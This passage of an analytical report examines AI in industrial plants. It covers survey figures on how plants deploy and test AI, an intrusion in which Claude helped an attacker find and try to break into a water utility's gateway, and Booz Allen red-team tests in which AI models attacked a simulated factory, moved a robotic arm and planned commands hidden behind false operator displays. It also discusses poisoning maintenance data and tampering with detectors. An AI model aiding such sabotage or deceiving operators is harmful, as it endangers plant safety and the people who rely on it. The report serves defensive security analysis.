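Companies may also keep incidents to themselves. About 237 of the 696 practitioners reported an incident in one year, while Kaspersky's worldwide review for one quarter contains roughly 40 entries. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since one entry can cover many victims and several respondents may work for the same company, but many incidents probably never become public. Food Engineering reports that in a 2025 IBM study, 13% of organisations said they had suffered breaches involving their AI models or applications. The most common route was a compromised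 application, API or plug-in from the AI supply chain. The study covered companies generally, and a breach of an AI application doesn't necessarily mean someone changed the model.

The main reason for the lack of dramatic cases is probably that such attacks are rare, since wrecked machinery is hard to hide and attackers have simpler ways to wreck it. Rarity is a much weaker explanation for the lack of known slow-poisoning cases. If a maintenance model missed a worn bearing because someone had falsified repair records, the plant might replace the bearing, retrain the model and never suspect an attack.

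### How many plants use AI, and how many test it

In a separate 2026 survey, SANS, which trains security staff, asked about AI in industrial plants. It presented the results with a marketing director from the security vendor OPSWAT (SANS Institute, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security*, 2026). GovEvents' *OPSWAT* lists the presentation among the events OPSWAT sponsors.

Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for "OT automation, production optimization or process control". Among operational deployments, 26% can write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26% of answers were "unsure". The article gives no sample size.

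The 26% figures don't apply to all industrial organisations. If all of the 37% had one operational deployment each, about 10% of organisations would have AI that could write to a control system (0.37 × 0.26), and another 10% wouldn't know whether theirs could. The true shares are probably lower, because some of the 37% are only running pilots.

The "unsure" answers are a problem for threat modelling because an owner who doesn't know whether the generator's failure predictor can write set points can't tell whether a stolen API password is the least or most serious threat. According to SANS's plausible explanation, the AI platform, cloud and automation vendors each supply part of the system, and none of them documents whether the whole system can send commands. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the report, recommends checking AI-generated set points against equipment limits, as plants already do with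 operators' inputs.

Some of the survey's other answers are harder to interpret. For example, 58% of respondents said they had seen adaptive malware designed to evade OT detection. Recognising such malware usually takes expert analysis, and only 18% were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, so some respondents may have been reporting a suspicion. Kaspersky describes the use of AI through most stages of an intrusion as still extremely rare, but an intrusion can involve adaptive malware without using AI at most stages.

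Takepoint Research asked more directly about protecting AI in a survey sponsored by the security vendors Nozomi Networks and BlastWave and the publication Industrial Cyber. Of the respondents, 87.7% were using, testing or planning AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions. The findings below come from Nozomi Networks' announcement of the results, *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), and from the SANS survey of 696 practitioners and a smaller group of security leaders.

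| What respondents reported | Share | Survey | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have controls against manipulation of AI tools and models | Just over one-third | Takepoint | Whether the controls work |
| They are very confident because they have tested those controls | 7.6% | Takepoint | Whether the tests imitated an attacker |
| They have formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety or continuity | 11.9% | Takepoint | Whether they also considered attackers and data sources |
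| They routinely run technical tests, such as threat hunting or red teaming | 14% of leaders | SANS | Whether the tests include AI |
| Their technical testing is ad hoc or lacks major elements | 43% of leaders | SANS | Whether the tests include AI |

None of these figures measures the share of plants that threat-model or red-team their AI. The 11.9% figure comes closest to measuring threat modelling, which requires deciding which outputs could cause physical harm. The share that red-teams AI is probably lower than the 14% of leaders who routinely test their industrial security, because a plant that has never tested its PLC network is unlikely to have attacked its own anomaly detector.

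Nozomi and BlastWave benefit if owners think their AI is poorly protected, and OPSWAT benefits from fear of AI-enabled attacks. The answers may still be accurate, but sponsors can influence which questions are included in a survey and which answers are emphasized in a press release, so small differences between the percentages deserve little weight.

The SANS survey also raises doubts about fallback plans. Every security leader who answered expected the plant to keep running through a complete IT failure, either on isolated control systems or by hand. But only 15% of practitioners said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. Switching off a compromised AI system is a much smaller loss, because conventional controllers and SCADA screens usually remain. If an intruder has corrupted those too, however, many plants may not be able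 to follow CISA's advice to return to non-AI control.

### What attackers can do

To sabotage a plant, an intruder needs to know which change will do damage. Kaspersky describes many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy", and two attacks in Israel show how these attempts vary.

At a food plant, an intruder switched refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, failed because an error in the code that checked for its target made it delete itself. The function meant to raise chlorine levels would also have failed, since it only added text to a configuration file. In its article on these attacks, Help Net Security calls the engineering knowledge such attacks require "the scarce ingredient".

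The scarcity of sophisticated attackers gives less protection against model tampering than against evasion, because raising a detector's alarm threshold takes almost no knowledge of the process. Protecting the model's settings is therefore urgent even if such attackers are rare.

Some groups are gathering the missing knowledge. TechTarget reports that Dragos, another security vendor, says several groups are now mapping control loops and stealing configuration files and alarm data. Alarm data could also help an attacker work out which readings a detector accepts.

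AI can supply some of this knowledge too. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies with help from Claude and GPT-4.1, two commercial language models. At Monterrey's water utility, the intruder was looking for data to steal until Claude identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target. Claude then tried to guess the gateway's passwords but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder saw anything behind it.

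AI models got much further in tests that the US consultancy Booz Allen published in October 2026. The models attacked an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that they met all eight objectives. The testers gave the models the network's boundaries but no code or engineering documents. One run went from a breached perimeter to actions inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model moved the robotic arm.

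In the finding most relevant to industrial AI, a SCADA gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. The model inferred that it could send commands to the controllers while showing operators false information. An intruder on the gateway would have much of the access that Erba and colleagues gave their attacker, who altered readings between the PLCs and the SCADA system. The tests suggest that this access is easier to obtain than it seemed before, but they don't show that an AI model could choose false readings that would get past an anomaly detector.

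InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that a person approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. This kept the tests safe, but it may also have helped the models if the approver stopped a mistake that would have damaged equipment and alerted the operators. Firewalls and network zones delayed or blocked some actions, and a local control setting stopped one attempt to start a motor remotely, but in other cases the models found another route.

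Booz Allen chose the plant and the objectives and didn't name the two AI models. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* says independent replication is needed to establish how widely the results apply. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since in September 2026 it launched a product to counter AI attackers along with a report on an earlier set of tests (Booz Allen, 2026).

Other experiments have proved more difficult. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* describes how Forescout researchers used AI to adapt an exploit for one PLC to another model. They succeeded, but only with a lot of expert help and more than $500 in AI fees for the final stage. A further attempt left the PLC unusable. Forescout also sells industrial security, so its conclusion that criminals have easier options goes against its commercial interest, which makes it somewhat more credible.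 The cost would hardly stop a government, though.

The security company Frenos tested ten unnamed models on planning attacks against industrial systems. The best three achieved complete success in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*. The models only planned the attacks, so they didn't have to deal with a controller that rejected a command.

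Defenders can work at the same speed. PNNL, a US government laboratory, used its ALOHA system to prepare a simulated water treatment plant for an attack with more than 100 steps (PNNL, 2026). This took three hours, whereas reconstructing such an attack would typically take weeks. Testers could extend an exercise like this to a plant's AI by adding false training records or a changed alarm threshold to the attack.
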